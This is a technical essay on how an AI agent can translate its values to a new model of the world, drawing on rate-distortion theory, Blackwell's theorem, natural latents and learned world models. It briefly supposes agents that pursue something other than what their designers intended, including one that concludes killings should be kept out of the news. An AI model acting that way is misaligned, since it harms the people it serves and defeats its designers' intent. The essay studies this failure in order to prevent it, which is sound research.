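In engineering, the designer usually sets the measure. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2022), in *A Linear Programming Approach for Resource-Aware Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, point out that rate-distortion theory gives no guidance on how to choose it. They note that many route planners for vehicles save computing time by keeping full map detail only near the vehicle, and they call this choice of what is relevant somewhat arbitrary. Wolpert and colleagues let the measure depend on the problem. Someone who studies a flock of birds, for example, may care about the flock's centre and not about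 any single bird. Wolpert and colleagues also advise trying several measures of accuracy.

This works if the designer knows what the compressed model is for and understands the fine model. The designers of the diamond agent knew only atomic physics, so they never formed a view about carbon-14 and are in the same position as the agent.

Data can partly determine the distortion measure through a relevance variable. As Abel notes, the information bottleneck then needs the joint distribution of the signal and that variable. Tishby and colleagues mention protein folding, where a database lists protein sequences beside their three-dimensional structures. For a bridge, the equivalent would be a list of fine states and their values. The fine model gives the agent a joint distribution of fine states and sensor readings, but it doesn't include the states' values.

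The old utility function does give a penalty for confusing two *coarse* states, |U(y) − U(y′)|. In the four-cell corridor, where only the right-hand end has any utility, the penalty is 0 for confusing two of the other cells and 1 for confusing any of them with the right-hand end. But a distortion measure compares a fine state with a coarse one, so to use these penalties the agent must already know which coarse state each fine state belongs to.

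That leaves the agent's own standards for revising its concepts, which have to be rich enough to decide new cases. LessWrong compares carbon-14 to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, we still have to choose whether to include chimpanzees, even if we know all the facts about their brains. People weigh a very wide range of considerations in making that choice, so the standards may be as complicated as the values themselves.

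### The circularity argument

The case against weighting by value has four steps:

1. To measure the value lost by representing fine state x as coarse state y, the agent needs the utility of x.
2. The old utility function covers only coarse states, so the only utility x has is its translated utility.
3. The translated utility of x depends on the bridge.
4. The agent needs the distortion measure in order to choose the bridge.

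Circularity like this does not always rule out a useful solution. The information bottleneck's distortion also depends on the bridge, but its self-consistent equations still have useful solutions because the fine model fixes what each fine state predicts, whatever the bridge does. When the agent compares translated utilities with old ones, nothing on the fine side is fixed.

To see the consequence, suppose that the bridge is an ordinary function f. The translated utility is then U′(x) = U(f(x)). Let the distortion be the gap between the translated utility of the fine state and the old utility of the coarse state that represents it:

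d(x,y) = |U′(x) − U(y)|.

The bridge only ever represents x by f(x), and

d(x, f(x)) = |U(f(x)) − U(f(x))| = 0.

So every function has zero distortion under every source distribution. The choice between them depends only on the size term, and the smallest function is the constant map, which sends all fine states to a single coarse state y₀. Its rate and entropy are both zero, and its description is very short. Every fine state then has utility U(y₀), so the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

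The same result holds for probabilistic bridges. Neither term in rate + β × average distortion can be negative, so the constant map, whose total is zero for every β, is always optimal. Any other bridge with a total of zero must have zero rate, so its coarse state does not depend on the fine state, and all fine states that can occur have the same translated utility.

In the four-bit world, there are 12,870 ways to call eight of the sixteen states good and the other eight bad. Each has a total of 1, including the one that reads the value bit correctly and the one that reads it backwards. Calling every state good, or every state bad, has a total of 0. If we drop the size term, all 65,536 functions from the sixteen states to the two coarse states tie, so the measure gives no basis for choosing among them.

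Measuring the loss by decisions gives the same result, because under the constant map all actions are equally good and no choice incurs a loss.

### Bisimulation and consistency

Bisimulation distance looks more promising because it also compares what happens next. Let the reward in each fine state be the old reward of the coarse state that the bridge assigns to it. The distance then rules out some bridges. Suppose that the value bit of the four-bit world never changes, while the pattern bits take new random values at each step. A bridge that classifies a state as good only if the value bit and the first pattern bit are both 1 merges two kinds of bad state: those with value bit 1, where each later state has a 50% chance of being good, and those with value bit 0, where no later state is good. With γ = 0.95, these two kinds are 9.5 apart, so merging them causes high distortion.

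But a bridge that reads only the first pattern bit passes the test, because the states it merges have the same reward now and the same chances of future reward, as measured by that bridge.

The constant map passes too. It gives every state the same reward, so the first term of the distance formula is always zero. If all distances start at zero, the second term is also zero, and further rounds change nothing. Since the formula has only one solution, all fine states are at distance zero from one another. Bisimulation checks that the translated rewards fit the fine model's laws, and a constant reward fits any laws.

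A similar problem arises in research on causal models. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, first looked for good simplified models by minimising inconsistency about the effects of interventions. If the simplified model is not fixed in advance, collapsing everything into one variable with one value achieves perfect consistency.

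Zennaro and colleagues therefore minimise

inconsistency + λ × information loss,

where λ sets the balance. To measure the information loss, they translate the simplified model's probabilities back into the detailed model, sharing them evenly among the detailed outcomes that were merged, and compare the result with the true probabilities. In their example, the detailed model covers environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer, and the simplified one leaves out stress. The inconsistency is zero but the information loss is about 0.44, so the two terms do measure different things.

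This information loss, applied to a bridge, would count every lost detail, including the pattern bits. Zennaro and colleagues suggest that a customised measure could give more weight to the more important parts of the system. An agent in an ontological crisis would then face the question of what is important again.

Their collapse also requires the freedom to choose the simplified model. An agent with a fixed old model cannot make the constant map lawful so easily. In the corridor, for example, a step right from the left end leads somewhere else under the old model, so an agent that is always "at the left end" breaks the old laws. The old model can therefore help rule out the constant map, but a purely value-weighted measure does not use this information.

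### Fixing verdicts on clear cases

Step 2 of the argument fails if the agent has some verdicts on fine states that don't come from the bridge. It might have stored old camera images with the coarse states it inferred from them, and it could use the fine model to work out what was in front of the camera. It could also ask people. LessWrong discusses having the agent query its programmers about ambiguous cases, but notes that if its old model described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, the agent may no longer know where to find any.

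A few verdicts are enough to rule out the constant map, but what they imply for the remaining states depends on the size term. Suppose the agent knows three verdicts in the four-bit world: the state with all bits at 1 is good, the state where only the value bit is 1 is good, and the state with all bits at 0 is bad. Let the distortion be infinite for contradicting a verdict and zero otherwise. The exponential formula then assigns each of the other thirteen states to "good" with probability 2/3, the share of good verdicts among the three. The rate is 0.17 bit, and the agent has learned nothing about those thirteen states.

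Description length works much better here. "Copy the value bit" is the only rule of the form "copy one bit" that fits all three verdicts, and it covers every state. An agent that relies on clear cases should therefore look for a short rule rather than a low rate.

The problem appears in unclear cases. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" might both fit every stored verdict about carbon. Choosing the first because it is shorter would make carbon-14 count as diamond for a reason unrelated to what the agent wants.

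The old verdicts may also be wrong, since they come from a model that the agent has just rejected. In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski considers how to learn from such a model. Students learn that electrons circle the nucleus like planets before they learn quantum mechanics, and this wrong model is still useful. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats a learned statement as certain. Demski proposes softer updates, which might only double the odds of a statement that the old model supports.

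Softness alone is not enough, because the old model can keep producing verdicts. Ten verdicts that each double the odds multiply them by 1,024, and the agent would eventually copy the old model's mistakes. Demski wants to limit the old model's *total* influence, so that each further verdict has less effect. If the first verdict doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by √2, the third by the fourth root of 2 and so on, the odds never grow by more than a factor of 4. Demski leaves open how to measure influence in general. Someone also has to choose the limit, and so decide how far to trust the old model.

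### Adding a predictive term

Another way out is to give up step 1 and let prediction do some of the work. The agent could minimise

rate + μ × predictive distortion + β × value-weighted distortion,

where μ is the weight on prediction. If the value term still uses translated utility, it is zero for every function, so prediction makes the whole choice between functions, and the failures of predictive distortion return unchanged.

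The value term penalises probabilistic bridges for splitting a fine state between coarse states with different utilities. De Blanc's middle cell is worth about 1.5 when the coarse cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, so representing it by either inner cell leaves a value gap of about 0.5.

This penalty can do harm. An example is the version of the four-bit world where the old model has only two states and predicts the value reading correctly in 75% of cases. With μ = 2 and no value term, the best bridge gets the value bit wrong a quarter of the time. Good states then have a translated utility of 0.75 and bad ones 0.25, so the agent still ranks them correctly. The total is 0.58, excluding a term that is the same for all bridges.

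Adding the value term with a large β penalizes random bridges so heavily that only functions remain. The constant map that calls everything good then has a lower total than copying the value bit, 0.79 against 1, so it is chosen. Copying the value bit becomes the better function only when the weight on prediction exceeds about 2.5. A value term meant to protect the agent's values can therefore remove a bridge that preserved their order.

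### Alternating between bridge and utility

An agent could also accept the circularity and iterate. It guesses a bridge, computes the translated utilities, finds the best bridge with those utilities held fixed, and repeats. The Blahut-Arimoto procedure also iterates between quantities that depend on each other, and it always converges to the global minimum.

In the four-bit world we can follow this exactly. Suppose that the first guess calls eight states good and eight bad. By symmetry the two coarse states stay equally common, and the exponential formula gives each fine state a new translated utility of

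1 / (1 + 2^(−β(2u − 1))),

where u is its previous translated utility. With β = 2, a state that starts at 1 moves to 0.80, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.59, and a state that starts at 0 rises in the same way. Both approach 0.5, so the agent ends up indifferent.

With β = 4, a state that starts at 1 settles at 0.90 and one that starts at 0 settles at 0.10. The agent keeps its distinction between good and bad, but it would have kept any other balanced split just as well, since each of the 12,870 splits leads to its own fixed point. The procedure preserves whatever the first guess was when β is above 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, and erases it when β is lower.

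The loop cannot correct a wrong guess, because no step brings in outside information. Alternation is only worth trying if something else, such as prediction or a set of clear cases, provides a good starting point.

### Value as a hidden variable

In *indirect rate-distortion*, an existing framework in information theory, the sender observes and compresses x, but the distortion depends on a hidden variable correlated with x. *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding* (Enttsel and Corlay, 2026) applies this framework to images that a machine will classify. The image is the observation, the true class is the hidden variable, and only errors about the class count as distortion.

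For a bridge, let the hidden variable V be the coarse state that a correct translation would assign. The agent has a probability p(v|x) for each possible answer, and the old utility function gives the cost of a mistake. Averaging over what the agent doesn't know turns this into an ordinary distortion measure:

d(x,y) = Σ p(v|x) |U(v) − U(y)|, summed over the coarse states v.

The Blahut-Arimoto procedure can then find the best bridge. Because the distortion measure does not depend on the bridge, the circularity is gone, and the constant map no longer automatically counts as low-distortion.

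Suppose diamond is worth 1 and everything else 0, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to carbon-14 crystals being diamond. Calling such a crystal diamond has a distortion of 0.3, and calling it something else has a distortion of 0.7, so no bridge can get below 0.3 for this state. Enttsel and Corlay stress this kind of limit because earlier work often assumed that the observation determines the hidden variable. In their example, the hidden variable is a fair bit, and the sender sees +1 or −1, depending on the bit, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Even the best guess, which takes the sign of the observation, is wrong 16% of the time.

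They also show that guessing first and compressing the guess is generally not optimal. Observations of 0.1 and 2 lead to the same best guess, but it is right with a probability of 55% for the first and 98% for the second, and good compression uses those probabilities. The same applies to carbon-14, where a very detailed bridge for the measure above always calls the crystal diamond and gives it a translated utility of 1. Averaging the old utilities over p(v|x) gives 0.7, which an agent should use if it only needs to score outcomes.

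As that comparison shows, this solution requires the agent to have a bridge already. The table p(v|x) is itself a bridge, since it gives each fine state a probability for every coarse state, and indirect rate-distortion is a way to compress it. In Enttsel and Corlay's setting, a classifier learned these probabilities from images labeled with the correct class. An agent would similarly need fine states labeled with the correct verdicts.

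According to *Collaborative Information Bottleneck* (2016), relevance in the information bottleneck amounts to indirect rate-distortion with *logarithmic loss*. The receiver assigns a probability to each possible outcome of the hidden variable, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true outcome. So naming value as the relevance variable and treating it as hidden are versions of one proposal. Both take the correlation between fine states and value as given, but they score mistakes differently.

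### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth discusses a version with two parties, a person and an AI that is supposed to help them. The person's utility depends on hidden variables in their own model of the world, such as whether a stranger is happy. Wentworth asks which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to these, and what "correspond" means.

One example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the AI's model corresponds to them. The AI could adopt the person's model, but then it would predict the world badly. If it keeps its own, the quantities the person cares about may be undefined.

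Wentworth also explains why observing the person doesn't supply the missing correlation. People choose based on their estimates of hidden variables, not the true values, and their choices don't reveal how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect. Asking people can also mislead the AI. If it shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking, the person will mark down the worlds where pictures of mass graves appear, and the AI may conclude that killings should stay out of the news. People also may never learn some of the facts they care about, such as whether a name they paid to have engraved on a departing spacecraft was actually engraved.

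Demski replied that nobody should impose a solution from outside the agent's preferences. On this view, it would be a mistake to find a correspondence between the two models and simply apply it, because the person also has preferences about how to handle a mismatch. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, plans based on it would be bad by the person's standards, even if the AI had the utility function exactly right. If the person does trust the AI's model, then reasoning from the person's own beliefs already leads to that model, so the AI loses nothing by starting from those beliefs.

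Demski means the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, because many of the beliefs they actually have are poor. The AI should use these endorsed beliefs to learn how to carry values over to a new picture of the world. People have some practice at this, since they often find that something they valued doesn't exist as they imagined it. Using endorsed beliefs is the fourth candidate for setting the distortion measure. It avoids an arbitrary choice by the designer, but the AI has to find out what people would endorse, and they may express their standards in the old vocabulary too.

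Wentworth agreed that a first-best solution needs this kind of reflection, but disagreed that there is probably no general way to find correspondences. Wentworth expects a method that works in most cases and reports an error in the others instead of returning a wrong answer. Ghosts, for example, should produce an error. The later theorem by Wentworth and Lorell about concepts that must carry over to a new model supports part of this hope, and it holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. But it doesn't guarantee that the variables people value meet those conditions.

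We can treat an error report as an extra coarse state, "no translation", with its own fixed distortion c. If c is 0.2, an agent that minimises distortion alone will report an error for carbon-14 crystals, because the best available verdict, "diamond", has a distortion of 0.3. If c is 0.4, it will call them diamond. Lowering c causes more interruptions but allows fewer doubtful translations, so choosing c is another value judgement. Wentworth accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle the error cases.

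In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy avoids the need to search for a bridge afterwards by building one into each hypothesis. Kosoy fixes one original model, in which the rewards are defined, and admits only hypotheses that refine it. Each hypothesis comes with an interpretation map ι from its own states to those of the original model, and this map must respect the original laws. The reward of a state s is then r(ι(s)), the same form as de Blanc's translated utility. The agent learns by shifting probability between these hypotheses.

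This would exclude too much if the old laws were precise. No bridge from the five-cell corridor to the four-cell one would respect them, so the agent could never come to believe in the fifth cell. Kosoy therefore lets the original model be vague, so that it gives a set of allowed probability distributions for what happens next instead of a single one.

In the corridor, making the old model slightly vague is enough to allow a mapping that breaks none of its laws. Suppose the model allows that a step from its second cell may leave the agent there. We can then map the second and third fine cells to that cell, and the other three to the remaining coarse cells in order. But if the third coarse cell is equally vague, the middle fine cell can map to either the second or the third coarse cell. These two interpretations predict the same observations, so no evidence can distinguish them, although they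 may differ in reward. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when such ambiguities exist. The designer also has to decide how vague to make each law before knowing what the new physics will be.

Kosoy shares Demski's view that the AI should start from the person's beliefs as well as the person's utility function. Kosoy argues that even with the same beliefs and goals, the AI could do better than a person who already acts nearly optimally, because it has other ways of observing and acting, including access to a programmable computer.

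A related argument is that an agent never abandons its ontology if its designers wrote both its prior (its initial probabilities for hypotheses) and its utility function in that ontology. When new evidence arrives, the agent either becomes increasingly confused or finds a way to model the evidence in the old terms. Its utility function still applies unchanged, so it never faces the crisis de Blanc describes, but it may stop pursuing what its designers had in mind.

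The diamond agent that imagines a giant computer made of classical atoms is an example. As noted on LessWrong, an agent that gives zero probability to all universes made of quarks behaves exactly as it would if it gave them all the same utility. The constant map also gives them all the same utility. An agent that switched models and used that map would be indifferent between all its options, while the diamond agent still acts for the sake of the diamonds it imagines.

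## One map for many possible values

An agent that doesn't know the utilities of its fine states might still find a good map by considering a set of utility functions and looking for a map that does well for each of them. If the set is certain to contain the correct function, weighting by value is no longer circular, because the agent can choose a map without knowing which function is correct.

Suppose the agent chooses a map first and learns its utility function u(a,x) afterwards. It then sees only the coarse state and takes the action with the highest average utility given that state. The map's worth for that utility function is the average utility the agent gets. Since the agent can work out what each label stands for, swapping the labels "good" and "bad" doesn't change the map's worth. Comparing maps this way tests which distinctions they keep, but not whether a bridge attaches the old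 utilities to the right labels.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one map is at least as good as another for *every* utility function. Take two maps, b and b′. The following statements are equivalent:

1. We can compute the output of b′ from the output of b, possibly by adding noise. (Statisticians call b′ a *garbling* of b.)
2. Every behaviour that is possible with b′ is possible with b, where a behaviour is a table with the probability of each action in each fine state.
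3. For every set of actions and every utility function, b is worth at least as much as b′.

If statement 1 is true, an agent with b can add the noise itself and act as it would have with b′, which gives statement 2. Statement 2 also implies statement 1. Suppose each action announces a coarse state of b′. An agent with b′ can announce its coarse state correctly, so by statement 2 an agent with b has a policy that makes the same announcements with the same probabilities. That policy is the computation statement 1 requires. Statement 3 follows from 2 because extra options can't lower the best result.

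Statement 3 implies statement 2 by a separating hyperplane argument. The behaviours possible with b form a closed convex set, because the agent can randomise between policies. If some behaviour possible with b′ lay outside this set, a hyperplane would separate it from the set. The hyperplane has one coefficient for each pair of action and fine state. Dividing each coefficient by the probability of its fine state gives a utility function for which b′ allows higher expected utility than b does, which contradicts statement 3. The source distribution matters only in this division, which requires every fine state to have positive probability.

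Some maps do pass this test. In the four-bit world, reading the value bit with 5% error is at least as good for every purpose as reading it with 11% error, because flipping the first map's output at random one time in fifteen gives the second map.

But for most pairs of lossy maps, neither is at least as good as the other for every utility function. If the maps are ordinary functions, one is at least as good as another for every utility only if its groups subdivide the other's groups. Two different groupings with the same number of groups can therefore never be ranked. There are 32,767 ways to split the sixteen fine states into two groups, and each is better than any other for some utility function. A map with a higher rate isn't always at least as good either. Keeping the three pattern bits has a rate of 3 bits and keeping the value bit has a rate of 1 bit, yet neither map is better for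 all utilities. Only maps that keep every distinction are at least as good as all others for every utility.

In a forum discussion of abstraction, one commenter wrote that "optimal lossless compression doesn't depend on your utility function, but optimal lossy compression does."

### Best maps that have nothing in common

Even a single utility may not put the details of the world in a fixed order of importance, so an agent cannot always start with a small map and refine it. Suppose there are twelve equally likely fine states, arranged in three rows and four columns. The agent can guess either the row or the column. A correct row guess gives a utility of 4, a correct column guess gives 5, and a wrong guess gives 0.

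With three coarse states, the best map records the row, and the agent always earns 4. Picking out three of the four columns would earn 5 three quarters of the time, or 3.75 on average. With four coarse states, the best map records the column, and the agent always earns 5. Row and column are independent, so the two maps share no information, and an agent that gains a fourth coarse state does best to discard everything its old map recorded.

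The benefit of adding a coarse state can also increase with the number of coarse states. Suppose a grid has two rows and three columns, and an agent earns 8 points for guessing the row correctly, earns 21 for guessing the column correctly, loses 1,000 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for not guessing. Its best average score is 0 with one coarse state, 8 with two and 21 with three, so the third coarse state adds more than the second.

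This can't happen on a rate-distortion curve, where each additional bit of rate adds no more value than the one before. The difference comes from whether we measure size by rate or by the number of coarse states. A map that outputs the column 63% of the time and "unknown" otherwise has a rate of 1 bit, the same as the map that records the row. It yields about 13.2 on average instead of 8, but it needs four coarse states.

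### Limiting what utilities can depend on

Blackwell's condition is strict because, for every difference between fine states, some utility function depends on it. The condition becomes weaker if utilities can depend only on the action and on some part of the world, called the system S. The fine state x gives a probability p(s|x) for each state s of the system.

Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem identifies the smallest map that is at least as good as every other map for all such utilities. This map puts two fine states in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for S.

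This map always allows the best action, since the average utility of an action depends on x only through p(s|x). Any map with fewer coarse states must sometimes confuse two fine states with different probabilities, p and p′, and this is harmful for some utility. For example, suppose one action has utility p(s)/|p| in system state s and another has utility p′(s)/|p′|, where |p| and |p′| are the lengths of p and p′ as vectors. The first action is better in the first fine state and the second is better in the second, so confusing the two states lowers the average utility the agent can achieve.

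In the four-bit world, two coarse states are enough if every candidate utility depends only on the value bit, and four are enough if one pattern bit might matter as well. The information bottleneck with S as the relevance variable gives the same grouping in the limit β → ∞. The agent doesn't need to know its exact utility, but someone still has to determine which features the utility could depend on, though this is easier. If the map has to be smaller than the theorem requires, the best information to drop varies between the candidate utilities.

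Utility functions can agree on the best smaller maps if they concern only the outcomes of actions and the agent has several ways to reach each outcome. Suppose there are four rows, five columns and ten prizes. The agent names a prize and guesses either the row or the column. A correct row wins the prize with 99% probability, a correct column wins it for certain, and a wrong guess wins nothing. Whichever prize a utility function rates highest, the best four-state map records the row and the best five-state map records the column, so all utility functions agree at both sizes even though the two maps have nothing in common.

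A small change makes the agreement depend on size. Suppose there are four rows, ten columns and ten prizes numbered to match the columns. Guessing the correct row again gives the agent a 99% chance of winning whichever prize it names. The agent can instead guess its exact cell, and a correct guess wins the prize with that column's number for certain.

With four coarse states, recording the row is best for every utility. With a fifth, an agent should single out a cell in the column of the prize it wants, such as column 3 for prize 3 or column 7 for prize 7. Agents that want different prizes therefore disagree about the best map until it has forty coarse states and can identify every cell. But perfect knowledge only raises an agent's chance of winning its favourite prize from 99% to 99.1%, so the four-state map is a good choice for all of them.

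An agent would need a world like this to choose a map without knowing its own values. But the agreement is built into these examples by hand, so we can't infer from them how often it occurs in physical environments.

### The price of breadth

In the four-bit world, a lossless map has a rate of 1 bit if only the value bit can matter. If the utility might equal any of the four bits, the map has to keep all of them, at a rate of 4 bits. Tolerating an 11% error on each bit that might matter halves both rates, so allowing for all four possibilities still takes four times the rate.

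Measuring the map by its description length gives a different result, because the rule "copy the input" is no longer than "copy the value bit". A designer who wants a short rule can therefore cover many possible values with almost no added length. This doesn't help an agent whose old model has only two states, because that model can't represent the extra detail.

With two coarse states, the agent has to compromise. Suppose each of the four bits is equally likely to be the one that matters, and the agent finds out which before it acts. If the map records a single bit, the agent makes no errors when that bit matters and errs half the time otherwise, for an average of 37.5%. A majority vote of the four bits, with ties settled by a coin toss, lowers the average error to 31.25%, even though it records none of the bits faithfully. Its error is the same whichever bit matters, and its rate is only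 0.625 bit. Recording one bit beats the vote only if that bit has more than a 37.5% chance of being the one that matters.

In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues found both kinds of compromise in a simulated agent. The agent starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and its goal appears in one of two known places. The researchers limited the rate between the true state and the agent's internal state and, like Abel, measured distortion as divergence from the best policy.

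If the two goals were on opposite edges, 1 bit was almost enough, since the agent only had to know whether to go up or down. With less capacity, it moved towards each goal half the time, a "coverall" strategy. If one goal was easier to reach, the agent specialised in it, and more so if that goal appeared more often. But the distortion measure encourages the agent to mix actions, because the divergence is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the best policy takes. An agent that measured loss by reward would have less reason to mix them.

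Similar tasks are easier to combine. The agent needed more information to reach goals in adjacent corners perfectly than goals on opposite edges, because the routes to the corners are longer and change direction. But at low capacity it did better with the adjacent corners, because the two routes share moves.

### Adding a task

Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, give a formula for the rate that several tasks need together. The map has to support a prediction for each task, and task q has its own loss and its own limit D_q on the average loss. The smallest possible rate is

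R(D₁, …, Dₘ) = min I(X;T̂), subject to average loss on task q ≤ D_q for every q,

where T̂ is the list of all the predictions. Each new task adds a condition that the map must meet, so the rate can rise or stay the same but never fall.

It can rise even if the new task has the same right answers as the old one. In one example, the source contains a fair bit Z and a second fair bit that indicates how reliable the labels are. The first task's label differs from Z 5% of the time when the second bit has one value and 45% of the time when it has the other. The second task swaps these error rates. The best prediction for both tasks is always Z, which is wrong 25% of the time.

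If we allow an error of 30%, the first task alone needs 0.337 bit. The map saves bits by getting Z wrong about 43% of the time where the label is close to random, but only 6% of the time where the label is reliable. These mistakes fall where they most increase the second task's error, which would be 44%. To keep both errors within 30%, the map has to spread its mistakes evenly, which raises the rate to 0.531 bit.

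The same can happen to an agent with two candidate utility functions. Both may have the same right coarse state for each fine state but differ in where a mistake does the most harm. A map that serves both then requires a higher rate than a map for either one alone.

We also can't tell from a map's rate which tasks it will support. For example, a map might group the numbers from 0 to 5 into pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. From the pair, we can determine whether a number is at least 2 and whether it is at least 4, and answering both questions takes 1.58 bits. But we can't determine whether it is at least 3, although answering "at least 2?" and "at least 3?" together takes only 1.46 bits.

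Furutanpey and Bunte also trained networks to reconstruct photographs from the internal features of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, by minimising the average error per pixel. The rest of the classifier still reached its original ImageNet decisions from these features. But the chestnut wing patch that distinguishes the blue grosbeak from the indigo bunting faded in reconstructions from the later layers.

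They then trained new classifiers to identify bird species. At the last layer they examined, classifiers that used the features told these two species apart 93.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for classifiers that used the reconstructed photographs. The test had only sixty photographs, so the gap amounts to six or seven photographs. We should still expect such a gap when loss is measured over pixels, because a wing patch covers very few of them.

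A larger experiment compressed image features for a classifier with 30 broad categories, aiming to lose no more than three percentage points of accuracy. Training the compressor on 240 finer categories as well, with a permitted loss of five points, raised the rate from 0.198 to 0.267 bits per pixel. On new images, the compressor trained on both sets of categories met both limits, while the one trained only on the broad categories met neither.

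Narrow training doesn't always destroy other information. On another image collection, Furutanpey and Bunte trained a compressor to preserve only the scores for 20 broad classes. An existing classifier for 100 finer classes was right only 41% of the time on the compressor's output. After they retrained that classifier on the compressed features, its accuracy rose to 60%, close to the 63% it achieved without compression. The compressor had kept information about the finer classes, although its training objective didn't guarantee this.

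### Learned models outside their training tasks

Value equivalence, which requires a model to be right only about the value of certain policies, raises the same problem when the policies change. The best-known example of value equivalence is MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. Its internal model learns to predict rewards, values and the system's actions, but does not have to predict images.

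*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three problems: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. It compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. The error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft problems, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner can't find a better policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

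MuZero normally uses its learned policy to guide its search. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning failed completely in the spacecraft problem and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole problem, but much less well than unguided search with the true rules.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) gives a more favourable account, in which the model becomes less accurate over long simulations but planning corrects for the errors. The two findings are compatible because guided planning mostly considers actions the agent already favours, where the model is most accurate.

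The experiment isn't a clean test of value equivalence. Errors also grew with simulation length when the models were used to evaluate MuZero's *own* policy, so the models had not fully learned even their narrow objective. Jinke He and colleagues also changed only the policy, not the reward.

Newer systems have a similar weakness. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three of them on simple control problems, such as swinging up a pendulum. They gave each model a random sequence of actions and compared the internal states it predicted with those it inferred from what actually happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn partly from rewards, scored well on the tasks but predicted poorly, sometimes even a few steps ahead. A broader objective doesn't guarantee a broadly useful model. The third system, LeWM, has a broader objective because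 it learns without rewards, but it also predicted poorly from images. Its task scores suffered too, because it uses its predictions to plan.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, consider the case where the world stays the same and the reward changes, which is the closest to an agent unsure of its utility. Their model computes the reward only from a short list of named properties, such as the agent's coordinates in a maze. A user can then replace the reward function with any other function of those properties, and the agent can plan for it without new experience.

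Here the user supplies the list, which has the same role as the system S in the Gooder Regulator theorem. For reliable transfer, the user also has to supply examples labeled with the correct property values. Otherwise, as Tamassia and colleagues point out, the model may learn any interpretation of the properties that suits the training task, and a new reward function would then reward the wrong states.

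Letting a reward shape the map is risky while the reward is still changing. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot learns its reward from demonstrations. When the reward and value estimates were also used to train the robot's internal states, those states collapsed in four out of five runs. During the collapse, the reward did not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and the number of successes fell by more than half. This resembles the constant map in the circularity argument, where a map and the values that depend on it fit each other perfectly but distinguish nothing.

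### Natural latents

The structure of the world may make some coarse variables useful whatever the agent wants. Wentworth's essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* suggests keeping only the information that is relevant to things far away. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun needs another star's total mass and centre of mass, but can ignore how the mass is spread inside it. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the second half of the trip from the choice of highway and the rough time of arrival. If most goals depend on effects at a distance, they require this information and little else.

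Wentworth and Lorell later turned the idea into their theorem on when an old variable must carry over to a new model. They call a variable Λ a *natural latent* over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The main result is that any variable M that satisfies mediation determines any variable Λ that satisfies redundancy. Once we know M, the two parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Λ that we compute from X₁ is independent of the value from X₂. But these two values are always equal. Independent quantities are always equal only if they are constant, so M leaves no uncertainty about Λ.

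The translatability theorem follows if we take the new model's variable as M and the old model's as Λ. If the models agree about X₁ and X₂, the old variable is a function of the new one. No weaker condition would guarantee this. The new model's variable might be X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. The old variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

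A natural latent also has a definite size, because it is both the least information that explains the correlation between the parts and the most information that both parts share redundantly. Any two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information, so there is no β to choose.

Real variables satisfy these conditions only approximately. Let ε₁ be the information, in bits, that the parts still share once we know M, and let ε₂ be the largest uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know only one of the parts. The uncertainty about Λ given M is then at most

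ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. The side that came up more often in the first batch can almost always be inferred from the second, with an average of 0.058 bit of uncertainty remaining. So any model that includes the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bit of uncertainty about which side that was.

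If the old utility depends only on a natural latent and the agent can keep all of that latent, the agent doesn't need to choose a distortion measure. Every fine state that can occur then has one correct coarse state, and any distortion measure that is zero for that coarse state and positive for the others has the same best bridge when β is large enough. If the map has to keep less information, the best bridge depends on the agent's values again. For example, temperature may be a natural latent, but an agent that can keep only one bit about it still has to decide where to divide high temperatures from low ones.

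A natural latent may not exist even approximately. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 11% of the time. No variable meets both conditions exactly. X₁ explains the correlation, but seeing only X₂ leaves half a bit of uncertainty about X₁. The bound is then 1 bit, which guarantees nothing because X₁ has only 1 bit of entropy.

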